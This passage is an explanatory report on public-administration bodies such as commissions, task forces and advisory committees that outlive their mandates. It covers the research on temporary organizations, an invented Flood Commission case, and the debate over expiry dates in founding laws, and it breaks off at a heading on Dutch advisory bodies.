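# Temporary organizations, task forces and advisory bodies that outlive their mandates

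## What a temporary body is and when it has outlived its mandate

A temporary organization is a group of people or organizations that comes together for a set task and is meant from the start to end. Governments use the form for commissions, task forces and disaster relief, and companies use it for construction projects, films and new products. Court juries and election campaigns are also temporary organizations. Many disband when their task is done, but others still hold meetings, employ staff or spend money long afterwards, sometimes because somebody needs them and sometimes because nobody got around to closing them. Scholars of public administration have argued since the 1970s over how readily government bodies end. Part of that argument is about definitions, since two people can disagree about whether the same committee still exists.

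### Temporary by design

Researchers more often define a temporary organization by its planned end than by how long it lasts. In *Temporary Organizing*, Bakker, DeFillippi and colleagues (2016) describe interdependent people or organizations with objectives and a time frame they agreed in advance. On this view, "permanent" means only open-ended, so a temporary body can last longer than a permanent one.

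*Research on temporary organizations* (Janowicz-Panjaitan, Bakker and Kenis, 2009) reviews differing uses of the word "temporary". Some researchers mean a short life, some mean a limit known at the outset, and some mean mainly the members' shared awareness that the organization will end. A short life is a poor test, since some technical projects run for more than fifteen years, longer than many ordinary firms. A known limit works better, and it can be a date, an event such as the delivery of a report, or a state of affairs such as the last refugee having left a camp. In this report, the end condition is the date, event or finished task that ends the body under its founding document. The organization theorists Lundin and Söderholm called this "institutionalized termination" in 1995.

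US federal law has a narrower definition. Congress added section 3161 of title 5 of the US Code, which appears in govinfo's *Government Organization and Employees*, in October 2000. It covers a commission, committee, board or other organization that a law or an executive order creates for a specific period of no more than three years to perform "a specific study or other project". The organization must also end when the study or project is complete, or when some condition related to completion occurs. The definition therefore excludes a task force that an agency head sets up on their own authority, even if it is short-lived.

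The definition is for hiring purposes and applies only within its own subchapter, which lets the head of such a body appoint staff outside the ordinary job-classification rules, borrow employees from other agencies at no charge and accept volunteers. The January 2025 executive order on the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, relied on this section. An appointment can last three years, and regulations from the government's personnel office allow up to two more. The section does not similarly extend the body itself, so on paper a job can last longer than the organization it belongs to. Career civil servants who joined with their agency's consent can return to their old post or a similar one if they apply at least 30 days before the job or the body ends.

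### Projects, task forces, commissions, committees and agencies

Names are a weak guide to what a body is, but five kinds are worth keeping apart.

A project is the broadest kind of temporary body. *Nothing so permanent as temporary* (Dalcher, 2015) quotes two professional associations, one of which defines a project as "a unique, transient endeavour" and the other as a "temporary endeavour" that creates a unique product, service or result. Many projects sit inside a larger organization and have no legal existence of their own, but some are legal entities, such as a company set up to make one film.

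A task force studies one problem and proposes an answer. The Florida Senate's *2026 Florida Statutes* (2026) limit a task force or committee to one year if no specific statute created it and three years if one did, and it ends once it completes its assignment. British usage is looser. In a parliamentary answer recorded in the UK Parliament's *HC Deb 17 March 2003 vol 401 cc499-500W* (2003), a Cabinet Office minister said that a task force has members from the wider public sector, charities or business, normally lasts under two years, and deals with a single issue. He also conceded that little distinguishes a task force from an ad hoc advisory group or a review.

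A commission of inquiry investigates a past event, usually a disaster or a scandal, and reports on what happened and who was responsible. The Warren Commission on the assassination of President Kennedy is the standard American example. Under section 14 of Britain's Inquiries Act, *End of inquiry* (2005), an inquiry held under the Act ends when the chairman, after delivering the report, notifies the minister that the inquiry has fulfilled its terms of reference. The minister can also end it earlier by notice.

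The name "commission" gives almost no indication of how long a body will last. The encyclopedia article *Commissions, Government* finds only one feature that all commissions share, which is that several people head them rather than one. Boundary commissions end once they have made their ruling, while the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 as a regulator, had no such end point.

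An advisory committee brings in outsiders to advise officials, who still make the decisions. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) explain in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, written for Congress, that the US law generally covers any committee that the President or an agency establishes or controls and that has at least one member from outside the federal workforce. Calling the committee a task force, panel, board or council does not change its legal position. Agencies reported 1,021 of these committees in the 2023 financial year, and statutes required 58 percent of them. They are the hardest kind of body to classify as temporary or permanent, because they are expected to last two years but officials can renew them. Florida avoids this ambiguity by using a separate name, "advisory council", for bodies that give continuing advice.

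A standing agency runs a programme, regulates an industry or pays out money. Its founding law has no end condition, so it continues unless the legislature abolishes it. A Florida task force, at least on paper, ends if nobody acts.

### What it means to outlive a mandate

A body's mandate is the task, powers and time that its founding document gives it. A body has outlived its mandate if it still exists after the task is done or the time has run out, and nobody with the authority to do so has granted it a further term. A body that is only winding up its work has not outlived its mandate. The *Explanatory Notes, Inquiries Act 2005* (2005) allow for work after the report, such as assessing costs, so an inquiry that spends some months on this is still within its mandate.

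People use the phrase for four different situations, and only two of them fit the definition.

In one case, the date passes with the task unfinished, so the body still has a reason to exist. This is common enough that Bakker and colleagues allow for it in their account of temporary organizations, where actual duration can differ greatly from what the parties agreed. The body's legal position depends on whether the wording sets a date by which it must report, which is only a deadline, or a date on which it ceases to exist.

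A temporary body can also outlive its mandate by staying in place after it has finished its task. One example is SEMATECH, an American research consortium of semiconductor manufacturers. *Terminating Institutionalized Termination* (2011) covers the period from 1980 to 1995 and shows how the consortium turned itself into a permanent organization after achieving its initial objective.

A temporary body has not outlived its mandate if its sponsor lawfully and formally gives it a further term, because the renewal extends the mandate. The sponsor is the official, agency, legislature or company that created the body and receives its work. Under the Hawaii State Legislature's *Temporary boards and commissions*, for example, a board that the governor sets up lapses after the second regular legislative session following its creation (or later, if federal grants depend on it) unless the legislature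 extends it by resolution. Repeated renewals can make a body permanent in practice, but a definition based on legal authority does not count such a body as having outlived its mandate.

The remaining situation is succession, in which the body ends and another takes over its work, staff or purpose. The British minister's answer on task forces also mentioned that some of them may become standing public bodies. In his corrected wording a month later, in the UK Parliament's *HC Deb 11 April 2003 vol 403 c417W* (2003), this happens where the need for a body's advice continues beyond its original life span. He named the Skills Task Force and the New Deal Task Force. It is unclear whether those two continued under a new status or ended and handed over to something else.

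Scholars disagree about when a public organization has ended. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) traces the disagreement to two views of government. Researchers who study political control count most structural changes as the end of one organization and the start of another, because politicians decide on each change. Some even count a change of name, such as when the Dutch government renamed its air traffic security service "Air Traffic Control Netherlands" in 1998. Researchers who study institutions over time count an organization as ended only when it no longer exists in any form. *Organizational Demography* (2017), by the same three authors, offers a compromise. It uses "termination" for abolition, merger or a split into new autonomous bodies. The broader term "transition" also includes absorption by another body and replacement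 by a successor with a new name or structure. However, a merger and an absorption can be hard to tell apart from outside.

### Four questions, and a flood

A single verdict of alive or dead loses too much. It is more useful to put four questions to any case:

- Does the legal entity survive?
- Do the staff and the money?
- Does the function?
- Do the powers?

The answers differ more often than one might expect. Even the legal question can be hard to answer, because someone has to keep a list of the bodies. The Florida Senate's *Review of Executive Branch Collegial Bodies* (2004) counted 654 boards, councils and similar bodies in the state's executive branch, and 101 of them had existed since before 2002 but were missing from the previous year's survey. The same review considered periodic checks on task forces unnecessary, on the grounds that task forces end by themselves within three years.

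Whether a body's function has ended is a separate question from whether the body has, because a government can close an office and continue its activity elsewhere. RAND's *Public policy termination* also draws this distinction. A body can also survive while its function changes. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which was never temporary, began by working on flood protection, soil erosion and hydroelectric power, and fifty years later the same legal entity was a large nuclear operator. *The theory of temporary organization three decades later* (Sydow, Lundin and colleagues, 2025) calls the small-scale version "project plasticity", meaning that a project can change a great deal while the people in it still see it as the same project. Members of a body are therefore not the best judges of whether its original task is over.

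An invented case shows how to apply the questions. After a river floods a city, the government creates a Flood Commission by order. The commission has nine members, twelve staff on loan from ministries, the power to summon witnesses and demand documents, and 18 months to report on why the defences failed. The order does not cover what happens afterwards. The case could end in three ways.

In the late ending, the engineers' model of the river takes longer than planned. Month 18 passes, nobody extends the term, and the commission keeps working until it reports in month 26 and disbands.

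In the lingering ending, the commission reports in month 17. The minister thanks the members, but nobody repeals the order. Four of the staff stay to answer queries, the members keep meeting twice a year, and by the third year they have started a study of drought.

In a handover, the commission reports in month 18 and the government repeals the order that week. Soon afterwards the environment ministry opens a Flood Defence Office, with six of the commission's staff and a permanent budget, to check that contractors build what the commission recommended.

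| Ending | Legal entity | Staff and money | Function | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late (between months 18 and 26) | Survives | Survive | Survives | Open to challenge |
| Lingering (in year three) | Survives | Survive in part | Ended; the members chose a new one | Survive on paper |
| Handover (after the repeal) | Ended | Half the staff, new money | Survives in part | Ended |

In the scenario where the commission ends late, it outlives its mandate by eight months, and its powers are what is most open to challenge. A witness summoned in month 20 could fairly argue that the power to issue the summons expired with the commission's term. If the minister had signed an extension in month 17, the commission would have done the same work in those eight months without leaving its mandate.

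The lingering commission is the clearest case of a body that has outlived its mandate. Its flood inquiry is over, but it still has some staff, an unused power to summon people, and a drought study that no sponsor asked for. In the handover, nothing has outlived its mandate, strictly speaking, but taxpayers' money is still being spent.

### When continuing is right

Whether a body should have continued is a separate question, and the need for the body is a useful guide to it. *Commissions, Government* gives the example of claims commissions, which hear demands for compensation. Such a commission should be temporary if the claims arise from a single episode, as with the Philippines War Damage Commission, and permanent if claims of that class will recur indefinitely. A sponsor can easily misjudge which kind of claims it faces. If a commission stays because the claims keep coming, its continuation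 corrects a bad forecast, though it would be better to say so in a renewal than to let the end date pass.

Florida law applies the same idea to advisory bodies and commissions set up by statute, which the legislature must terminate when they are "no longer essential to the furtherance of a public purpose". By that standard, the overdue Flood Commission has a decent case for continuing, since a city about to rebuild its defences needs the findings even if they arrive late. The Flood Defence Office also has a case if the works will take ten years and no existing inspectorate could check them. The drought study may be worth doing, but nobody with the authority to approve it has decided that it is, or asked whether a panel of flood specialists is the right group to do it.

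Keeping a temporary body going is a problem when its official purpose has ended. Commissions also serve purposes that their founding documents leave out. The encyclopedia article lists patronage, delay and pacifying a "clamorous group" among them. None of these ends when a commission delivers its report, and its seats, for example, can still be given out as favours.

Closure can also be a mistake. The Inquiries Act lets a minister stop an inquiry before it reports. The official notes to the Act justify this power with cases where new evidence makes the inquiry unnecessary or shows that it has the wrong focus. Another minister could use the same power to stop an inquiry that people still need.

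## Deciding whether a job suits a temporary organization

A sponsor who needs a job done can give it to an existing department, create a permanent office for it, or form a group that will disband afterwards. Such temporary groups are common. *Projectification without projects?* (Geraldi, Stjerne and Wenzel, 2025) cites estimates that about a third of all work in Western economies takes place in projects. But people behave differently when they expect their group to end, and only some jobs benefit from this.

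The evidence on temporary organizations is thin given how popular projects are. Much of it is case studies and untested propositions. In *On temporary organizations*, Burke and Morley (2016) found it scattered across fields whose researchers often don't engage with one another's work.

### Time, task, team and transition

Most researchers start from the theory that Lundin and Söderholm (1995) proposed in *A theory of the temporary organization* to supplement traditional project-management wisdom. They objected that mainstream organization theory assumes organizations are, or should be, permanent. They centred their theory on action rather than decision, since a temporary organization exists to get something done. The theory's four concepts, now called the four Ts, are time, task, team and transition.

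A temporary organization has limited time from the start, and Geraldi and colleagues call the point where that time runs out a "temporal cliff". The organization exists to do a task, which can be unique or recurring. A sponsor can pick team members to suit the task, but they may never have worked together before, and they disperse afterwards.

Transition, the least intuitive of the four, means that the people involved expect a real difference between how things stand before and after the organization's work. Geraldi and colleagues distinguish actual change from symbolic change, which is a change in what people expect and believe. A commission can achieve either without the other. For the invented Flood Commission, the actual change is that engineers learn what went wrong, and the symbolic change is that residents believe somebody has looked into it properly.

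Lundin and Söderholm also described four phases. According to Janowicz-Panjaitan and colleagues, they drew on the life-cycle model in a 1987 guide from the Project Management Institute. The names need some translation:

- In "action-based entrepreneurialism", somebody gets the work moving and persuades others that it needs doing.
- In "fragmentation for commitment building", the founders cut a piece out of the continuous flow of work, with its own task and time limit, so that people can commit themselves to it.
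- In "planned isolation", the team gets on with the work and keeps outside disturbance to a minimum.
- In "institutionalized termination", the team dissolves, as everyone has expected from the start.

Roughly, time and task matter most when the founders set the organization's boundaries, the team matters most while it works in isolation, and transition matters most at the end, when someone else has to take up the result.

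Sydow and colleagues, including Lundin himself, complained in 2025 that researchers often cite the four Ts but have rarely criticised or developed them. They want research to pay more attention to what people in projects do and the tensions they must manage. Researchers have already written a lot about one of these tensions, between autonomy and embeddedness. The Flood Commission, for example, needs to be independent of the ministry whose defences failed, but it also needs that ministry's data and has borrowed some of its staff.

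They add a tension between stability and change, which meet in project plasticity, and illustrate it with a construction project involving several organizations. They do not make plasticity a fifth T, because the tension runs through all four. Plasticity is useful to a sponsor, since a commission that set out to examine the concrete can turn to poor maintenance without starting again. However, a task that keeps changing may never reach a point where everyone agrees it is finished.

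Other scholars have changed the list. *The role of transition in temporary organizations* (Jacobsson, Burström and Wilson, 2013) removes action as a separate element and treats transition as the link between a temporary organization and the permanent one around it. Grabher (2026) uses six Ts, adding territory and things.

### What an expected end does to a group

The case for an expected end goes back to Miles's 1964 work on innovation in education. He argued that limits on time, goals, personnel and space, together with protection from outside stress, help people work vigorously. He also thought members of a temporary group feel freer to experiment, because any colleagues they upset will not be around later to punish them.

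In *Time matters*, Bakker and Janowicz-Panjaitan (2009) expected temporary organizations to be more creative than permanent ones but worse at passing on what they learn, and they proposed the same three reasons for both. Members of a temporary group have no shared future and often no shared past, so they concentrate on the present. With less to distract them, they are more likely to become so absorbed in the task that they lose track of time. They also fall out of step with the rhythms of surrounding organizations, which frees them from routine.

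*It's Only Temporary*, published in 2013 by Bakker, Boroş and colleagues, tested parts of this in an experiment. The researchers put 267 managers who were starting executive master's programmes at a Dutch business school into 89 teams of three. Each team had 45 minutes to devise an advertising campaign for Google, with a budget and a newspaper advertisement. The researchers told half the teams that they would work together only for that task, on that day, and the other half that they would stay together for the whole one-year programme. Neither statement was true, as the researchers explained afterwards. They dropped five teams that misremembered how long they would be together, which left 42 in each group.

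In questionnaires after the task, the one-day teams reported a stronger focus on the present (2.48 against 2.31 on the researchers' scale) but less absorption in the task (3.48 against 3.72), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted for absorption. Both differences were statistically significant, and each was a little under half the typical spread between teams. The one-day teams also seemed to rely more on quick rules of thumb to handle information, but this result was only marginally significant and came from a questionnaire scale with poor internal consistency. In both groups, teams with more conflict were less cohesive, though the link was weaker in the one-day teams.

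Bakker and colleagues suggest that teams with a short time horizon concentrate on finishing the task and pay less attention to how they do it. This explanation fits their results, but they proposed it after seeing them. The experiment compared a short horizon with a longer one, not a temporary team with a permanent one, and it covered only the first 45 minutes of working together. It did not show whether either group produced better campaigns.

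Even so, the result on absorption counts against the 2009 argument, which proposed absorption as one of three ways an expected end makes people more creative. The evidence did support a stronger focus on the present, but that finding fits the pessimistic half of the argument at least as well as the optimistic half, because a team that thinks little about the future has little reason to write anything down for later use.

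Groups pace themselves by their deadline, so the length of the horizon is not the only thing that matters. In exploratory studies published in 1988 and 1989, Gersick found that temporary groups did not move steadily through a series of stages. According to Janowicz-Panjaitan and colleagues' summary, a group settled on an approach at the outset and kept to it until about halfway through its time, then replaced it and made rapid progress. A second settled period followed, and the group finished in a burst of activity just before the deadline. Engwall and Westling described a similar turn in 2004, in a project that began ineffectively and then abruptly became structured and effective.

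This is hard to reconcile with Lundin and Söderholm's orderly phases. Janowicz-Panjaitan and colleagues suggest that both accounts could be right, with groups under a project manager progressing more steadily than groups that manage themselves. Either way, if the Flood Commission has 18 months, a poor outline in month four is not necessarily a bad sign, and month nine is a good time for its sponsor to offer new information or question its approach. The pattern depends on members taking the deadline seriously, so the midpoint probably has less effect if they expect the sponsor to extend it.

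### Trust and roles among strangers

Members of a temporary group often have to rely on one another before they can find out who is reliable. In 1996 Meyerson and colleagues proposed that they rely on "swift trust". As Janowicz-Panjaitan and colleagues explain it, people under time pressure cannot collect evidence about individuals, so they judge by category. The lawyer on the Flood Commission trusts the hydrologist's figures because hydrologists usually know about rivers. Members bring this trust with them from outside the group and suspend their doubts for the time being.

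Bechky disputed part of this in 2006 after studying film projects. She found that the work was well structured and that people coordinated it through roles everyone understood. The two accounts may describe different kinds of group, since film crews form repeatedly with the same roles, whereas Meyerson and colleagues had in mind groups that come together once. Ness and Haugland found in 2005 that ordinary trust also developed in fixed-term relationships between companies, where hierarchical controls could give the parties enough confidence to work together.

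Miles thought the lack of a shared future freed people to experiment, but Heide and Miner argued in 1992 that it can also encourage opportunism, because nobody will have a chance to retaliate. A sponsor who appoints strangers should therefore not rely on goodwill alone. Clear roles help, as does some control over what members might exploit, such as expenses or access to confidential material.

But clear roles have drawbacks too. In Goodman and Goodman's 1976 study of twenty theatre productions, clearer roles went with better task accomplishment but less innovation and less professional growth among members. The result needs some caution, because Goodman and Goodman wrote that they could not find "even crude measures for comparing task effectiveness". If it holds, a sponsor who wants one sound report should define everybody's job closely, while one who wants new ideas, or will need the same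 people for the next job, should leave the roles looser.

### The costs, and why each is a reason to keep the team

The best-known drawback of a temporary organization is that its lessons are lost when it dissolves. *The Co-ordinative Practices of Complex Temporary Networks* (Peters and Pressey, 2013) quotes an earlier study by Lindner and Wald, which found that project knowledge fragments when the team dissolves and that routines and organizational memory "hardly emerge". People often move to their next project before anybody has recorded what they learned, and managers end up solving the same problems again. The focus on the present that Bakker and colleagues measured may partly explain this.

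The risk of losing knowledge is also the most respectable reason not to disband a temporary organization. If only the Flood Commission's engineers understand its model of the river, the ministry will want to keep them available. In the version of the story where the commission lingers, this is why staff stay on. The knowledge has to be handed over before the end date. The sponsor can require the team to deliver the model and its documentation as part of the job, and can have a member of the permanent staff learn to run it.

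A temporary organization may also have only weak ties to the permanent one that has to use its work, partly because it works in isolation. Lundin and Söderholm, like Miles, thought that isolation protects a team from disturbance and helps it overcome the inertia of ordinary organizations, but Engwall stressed in 2003 how much projects depend on their surroundings. Scarbrough and colleagues compared two construction projects in 2004 and suggested that the better a project combines knowledge internally, the harder it becomes to share that knowledge with the parent organization.

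If nobody in the permanent organization has followed the team's work, nobody there is ready to act on it. The team can then truthfully say that only it can carry out its recommendations. In this way, a body set up to investigate can acquire a mandate to implement. Part-time members who keep their ordinary jobs would strengthen the team's ties to the permanent organization, but they may find the arrangement stressful. Keith found in 1978 that involvement in temporary systems was associated with more work-related tension and strain among part-timers who still had their regular work to do.

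Members also have another job to go to afterwards, or need to find one. Peters and Pressey, who followed two British construction projects worth about £8 million each over 24 months, treat conflicting loyalties as a characteristic of temporary organizations, because participants have "home" organizations. The home employer usually controls a member's next post and often their performance review. Leadership seems to matter less in this setting. Keegan and Den Hartog reported in 2004 that an inspiring leadership style was less strongly related to outcomes such as motivation and commitment among people working under project managers than among those working under line managers.

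The evidence that members slack off as the end approaches is weaker than managers tend to assume. In a 1987 study of organizations that had announced their own closure, Sutton found that effort stayed constant in some cases and rose in many others, contrary to management's predictions. The greater risk may be that good people leave early for a secure job. A sponsor can keep them by promising an extension, and members with no post to return to have reasons to ask for one. US law gives some career civil servants a right of return, which reduces this pressure.

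Closing a temporary body involves recording its lessons, briefing the permanent staff and finding posts for its members. All three tasks give people an honest reason to continue at about the time the body should be closing. A sponsor can largely predict what they will require before choosing the form. If they would take more resources than keeping the group, the job probably belongs in a permanent office from the beginning.

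### Features that favour a temporary body

The job should have a finish that an outsider could recognise. The mandate "report on why the defences failed" has such a finish, but "make the city safe from floods" does not. In 1993, Turner and Cochrane proposed classifying projects by how well defined their goals and methods are. A temporary organization can cope with uncertain methods if its timetable has slack. Uncertain goals are a bigger problem because nobody can tell when the group has reached them. Geraldi and colleagues also point out that the original objectives may lose their relevance as work proceeds. Even a recognisable finish does not guarantee that the organization will close, since SEMATECH continued after achieving its initial objective.

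The job should also come up rarely. Janowicz-Panjaitan and colleagues describe an emerging consensus that temporary organizations are better than permanent ones at achieving a particular goal, especially when the goal is change, but less efficient in the long run. They add that the propositions behind this view still needed empirical testing in 2009. The reasoning is still plausible. Little is lost when a team's lessons disappear if its sponsor will never face the job again, but a sponsor who faces it every other year has to relearn them each time.

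Finally, the job should leave no lasting duty to people outside the body. Residents may appeal a decision, contractors may need an inspection and claimants may turn up late, and all of them need somebody to deal with. A temporary organization can still do the part of such a job that has a clear end if the sponsor names a permanent office to handle the rest before work begins. Without such an office, closing the body means abandoning people who relied on it, so ministers will be reluctant to close it.

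Four jobs that might follow the invented flood show how these features combine:

| Job | Recognisable finish | Recurrence | Duty to outsiders afterwards | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain why the defences failed | Yes, the report | Rare | Little beyond access to records | Temporary commission |
| Compensate victims of this flood | Yes, the last settled claim | Rare, if the flood was exceptional | Late claims and appeals | Temporary claims body, with a permanent office for what remains |
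| Redraw the flood map every five years | Yes, each new map | Regular | Corrections between editions | Permanent owner, with a new team for each map |
| Inspect the new defences | No | Constant | Continuing, since residents depend on it | Standing inspectorate |

The compensation job is the hardest to judge because, as with any claims commission, the sponsor has to predict whether similar claims will recur. Choosing a temporary body also gives up some ability to respond if that prediction is wrong. In their overview of temporary organizing, Bakker and colleagues describe March's "disposable organization" as aiming for high short-term efficiency but only modest adaptability. A temporary body is therefore a safer choice when the job's circumstances are unlikely to change before the work is done.

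### When the job recurs

The sponsor of a recurring job can keep a small permanent unit and assemble a new team each time, as film companies do. This works in film partly because the roles stay the same from one production to the next even though the crews change. But Whitley argued in 2006 that where roles are separate and stable, learning tends to stay with individuals instead of the organization. The government may know an experienced flood cartographer who could work on the next map, but it cannot be sure she will be available.

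Some organizations therefore set up a project management office, a permanent unit that supports a portfolio of projects and helps each one learn from the others. Rehiring people is a simpler way to carry knowledge from one project to the next. In Peters and Pressey's study, some team members worked on both construction projects. For the five-yearly flood map, the permanent owner could keep the data and methods, rehire two or three people from the previous round and recruit new people for the other posts. Each team would still end, and the sponsor could acknowledge that the need for maps continues.

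A different solution is to keep the team and make the work periodic. Geraldi and colleagues studied this at a customer-owned financial firm with more than 1,000 employees, which had moved its IT department away from conventional projects. They drew on observation between March and December 2018 and on 30 interviews with 28 people. Teams stayed together and worked in ten-week cycles, divided into two-week "sprints". Every ten weeks, staff from across the department met to set priorities, which stayed fixed until the next meeting. Unfinished work went back on a list for a later cycle, and nobody treated it as a failure.

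This removed much of the disruption of a temporal cliff. The firm did not have to dissolve and rebuild teams, and one interviewee said it could change strategy significantly every ten weeks without stopping large projects halfway. However, the study covers one firm and relies on what people there did and said. It did not measure the new arrangement against the old one. Geraldi and colleagues also warn that such cycles may encourage short-term thinking.

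The larger difficulty for a public sponsor is that a ten-week cycle does not set a condition for ending the team. At the end of each cycle the team considers what to do next, but it has no set occasion to consider whether it should still exist. This arrangement suits work that will never be finished, such as maintaining a bank's software or a city's flood warnings. Anyone who chooses it is setting up a standing body and should give it the budget and supervision of one.

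## Writing the end into the founding document

Whoever drafts the order, decree or statute that creates a temporary body has to settle what will end the body, what happens if nobody acts, how far anyone may extend its term, and who will judge whether it should continue. The invented Flood Commission could drift into studying drought because its founding order did not cover what would happen after its report.

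### Choosing what ends the body

A calendar date is the easiest end condition to check, because nobody has to assess the work. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) cites the 1974 Act that set up the US Federal Energy Administration, with an end date of 30 June 1976. Congress later moved the date to the end of 1977.

The most common problem with an end date is that it arrives before the task is finished. *De staat van advies* (de Vries, 2001), by the Dutch interior minister, reported that government advisory bodies had mostly missed the deadlines ministers gave them between 1997 and 2000. The people involved thought a better report was worth the wait. A drafter can allow for this by setting the body's end date later than the report's deadline. The Flood Commission's report could be due in month 18 and the commission could end in month 24, so that a late report would not put the commission's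 powers in doubt.

The first US bankruptcy law, passed in 1800, included two other precautions. It was to last five years "and from thence to the end of the next session of Congress", presumably so that it would not expire while Congress was out of session and unable to extend it. The law also allowed officials to complete any case already under way when it expired. Congress repealed the law after three years, so neither precaution was tested.

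Delivery of a report is a better end point for a commission because it ties the end to the work, but it also lets the commission decide when to finish. A commission that wants to continue can issue an interim report, then a main report, then a supplement answering its critics, and call none of them final. The drafter can prevent this by naming an event that an outsider can date, such as the day the minister receives a document that answers the questions in the mandate.

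Ending a body when it reaches a measurable result suits jobs whose length nobody can predict, such as settling claims. The danger is a vague goal. Gersen compares temporary laws with venture capital, where investors release money in stages and can abandon a company at set points, and suggests that legislators may find such milestones harder to specify in advance. One test of a draft is whether a supporter and an opponent of the body would agree on whether it had reached the goal. Wording such as "until the engineers certify the walls at the seven breached sites" would leave them little to argue about.

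Even a clearly defined result may never occur. Congress passed the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 as a temporary measure because it expected the Depression to end. In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) cites the act as a case where legislators could foresee what would make a law obsolete, but she thinks such cases are hard to identify.

The last option is to let the money run out. The US Constitution limits army appropriations to two years, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit in 1787 because it would force Congress to debate the army and vote on it again at least every two years. Gersen points out that about a third of the federal budget needs approval every year and so works much like temporary legislation. That spending draws anything from little attention to a fierce fight.

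Running out of money is a poor end condition for a small advisory body. It may stop the work halfway, or not at all, since unpaid members can keep meeting. The staff leave, but the legal entity and its powers remain. A body can also delay its end by spending slowly.

Because these conditions have different weaknesses, a drafter can combine them. For example, the Flood Commission could end 60 days after the minister receives its report or at the end of month 24, whichever comes first. The commission would then close early if it reported promptly, and an unfinished report could not keep it open indefinitely.

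### What happens if nobody acts

Every founding document determines whether the body ends or continues if nobody acts, even if the drafter never thought about it. Gersen observes that this default is the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws, since a legislature can extend a temporary law and repeal a permanent one. The default still matters because acting is hard, especially when several people have to agree.

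An example with invented numbers shows how much the default can affect a body's survival, even when opinions of the body stay the same. Suppose that three actors must all agree before anyone can change the default, that they decide independently, and that each favours keeping the body with probability 0.6. If the body is permanent, it ends only when all three want it gone, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so it survives with probability 0.936. If the body expires unless they extend it, it survives only when all three want to keep it, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216.

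If the sponsor can renew the body alone, the body survives with probability 0.6. Letting the sponsor move the end date alone therefore removes slightly more than half of the effect of making expiry the default. A US agency that renews an advisory committee it set up itself has nearly this much control.

In the First U.S. Congress, members argued over whether a law on import duties should expire. Some thought an end date unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that without one, the president or a single house could block the repeal. James Madison's proposal for an end date passed. The House, the Senate and the president roughly correspond to the three actors in the illustration, except that Congress can override a veto.

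The assumption of independence is unrealistic, since the three actors may belong to one party or read the same damning newspaper story. The default matters less as their views become more alike. With a correlation of 0.5 between their views, the permanent body survives with probability 0.768 and the expiring one with 0.408. If they always agree, the body survives with probability 0.6 under any of the rules.

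Bargaining also weakens the default's effect on survival. Suppose that two actors who agree can always win over the third by offering something in return. The majority then gets its way under both defaults, and the body survives with probability 0.648 whether it is permanent or expiring. The default still affects who has to make the offer, since supporters must win over anyone who objects to renewing an expiring body, while opponents must win over anyone who objects to closing a permanent one.

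| Rule | Independent views | Correlation of 0.5 | A lone dissenter always gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent; all three must agree to end it | 0.936 | 0.768 | 0.648 |
| Expiring; all three must agree to extend it | 0.216 | 0.408 | 0.648 |
| Expiring; the sponsor alone can renew it | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The illustration also assumes that the three actors consider abolishing the permanent body every year, but they don't have to, because it has no end date to prompt them. If they considered abolition in only one year out of four, the body's chance of surviving a typical year would rise from 0.936 to 0.984.

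### Gersen's case for expiry, and the case against

According to Gersen, giving a law an end date may make it more or less likely to last, because the date also changes how people behave before it arrives. Opponents of a three-year law have little reason to spend effort repealing it in year two when they can block its renewal in year three. Legislators may also pass temporary measures more readily, and Gersen mentions anecdotal evidence that they do. An end date could therefore shorten the lives of individual bodies while increasing the number that governments create.

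His main argument is that a legislature that has to decide again in three years will know more by then, which is valuable when the original decision was likely to be wrong. Time also helps after a frightening event, because people tend to overestimate a danger they have just seen, and politicians often cannot resist the demand to do something. A temporary law lets them act without a long-term commitment. For example, the government of a city that has just flooded can respond at once with an expiring commission and consider a permanent flood agency later. Finally, lobbyists who know they must come back have more reason to be honest, because legislators can punish them later for misleading claims.

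These benefits depend on somebody using the new information. Gersen's examples show that Congress does so unevenly. It extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers and made it permanent despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring. But it let a tax exclusion for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992 and a ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004. Without a comprehensive study to draw on, Gersen concluded only that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination was the norm.

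Kysar disagrees with him and wants legislatures to prefer laws without an end date by default. She calls these laws "lasting" because a legislature can still repeal them. For example, Congress wrote a travel ban on HIV-positive foreigners into law in 1993 and lifted it in 2008, after medical opinion had changed, without an end date to prompt it. But the ban had been law for 15 years by then, so the example also supports the case for end dates. Her deeper objection is that Congress makes and enforces its own rules, so it can evade the discipline an end date is supposed to impose.

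Most of Kysar's evidence comes from tax. Fewer than two dozen minor tax provisions were due to expire in the early 1990s, but by 2010 a congressional list of expiring provisions had 251 entries. She argues that members of Congress had learned to use end dates to make tax cuts look cheap, since the official cost estimate covers only a limited number of years and a cut that expires before the period ends appears to cost less.

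Gersen and Kysar also differ over lobbying. In Gersen's simplest case, a benefit worth *v* each year is worth *v*/(1 − *δ*) today if it lasts forever, where *δ* is the value today of one unit of benefit next year. With *δ* at 0.9, a permanent benefit of 1 a year is worth 10, and the same benefit for four years is worth about 3.4. Interest groups should therefore offer less for a temporary law, although Gersen allows that legislators might gain more overall from a series of short deals. Kysar thinks they do, because interest groups gather again at every end date and legislators collect campaign money and other favours each time.

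Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, replied that Kysar's case is compelling for tax but that she applies it too broadly. Their objection seems right for temporary bodies. An advisory commission costs too little for anyone to set its end date as an accounting trick, and Kysar herself relaxes her presumption for emergencies and experiments, which are among the most common reasons to set up a commission. Her point about lobbying applies better to these bodies, because a trade association with a seat on an expiring committee has a reason to lobby the sponsor before every renewal.

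There is also some evidence that temporary laws do end. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) found that most of the temporary laws he studied in Israel had expired. Such laws grew from 3.49 percent of legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth. Unlike organizations, however, laws have no staff to ask for their renewal.

### Capping extensions: the Dutch advisory bodies

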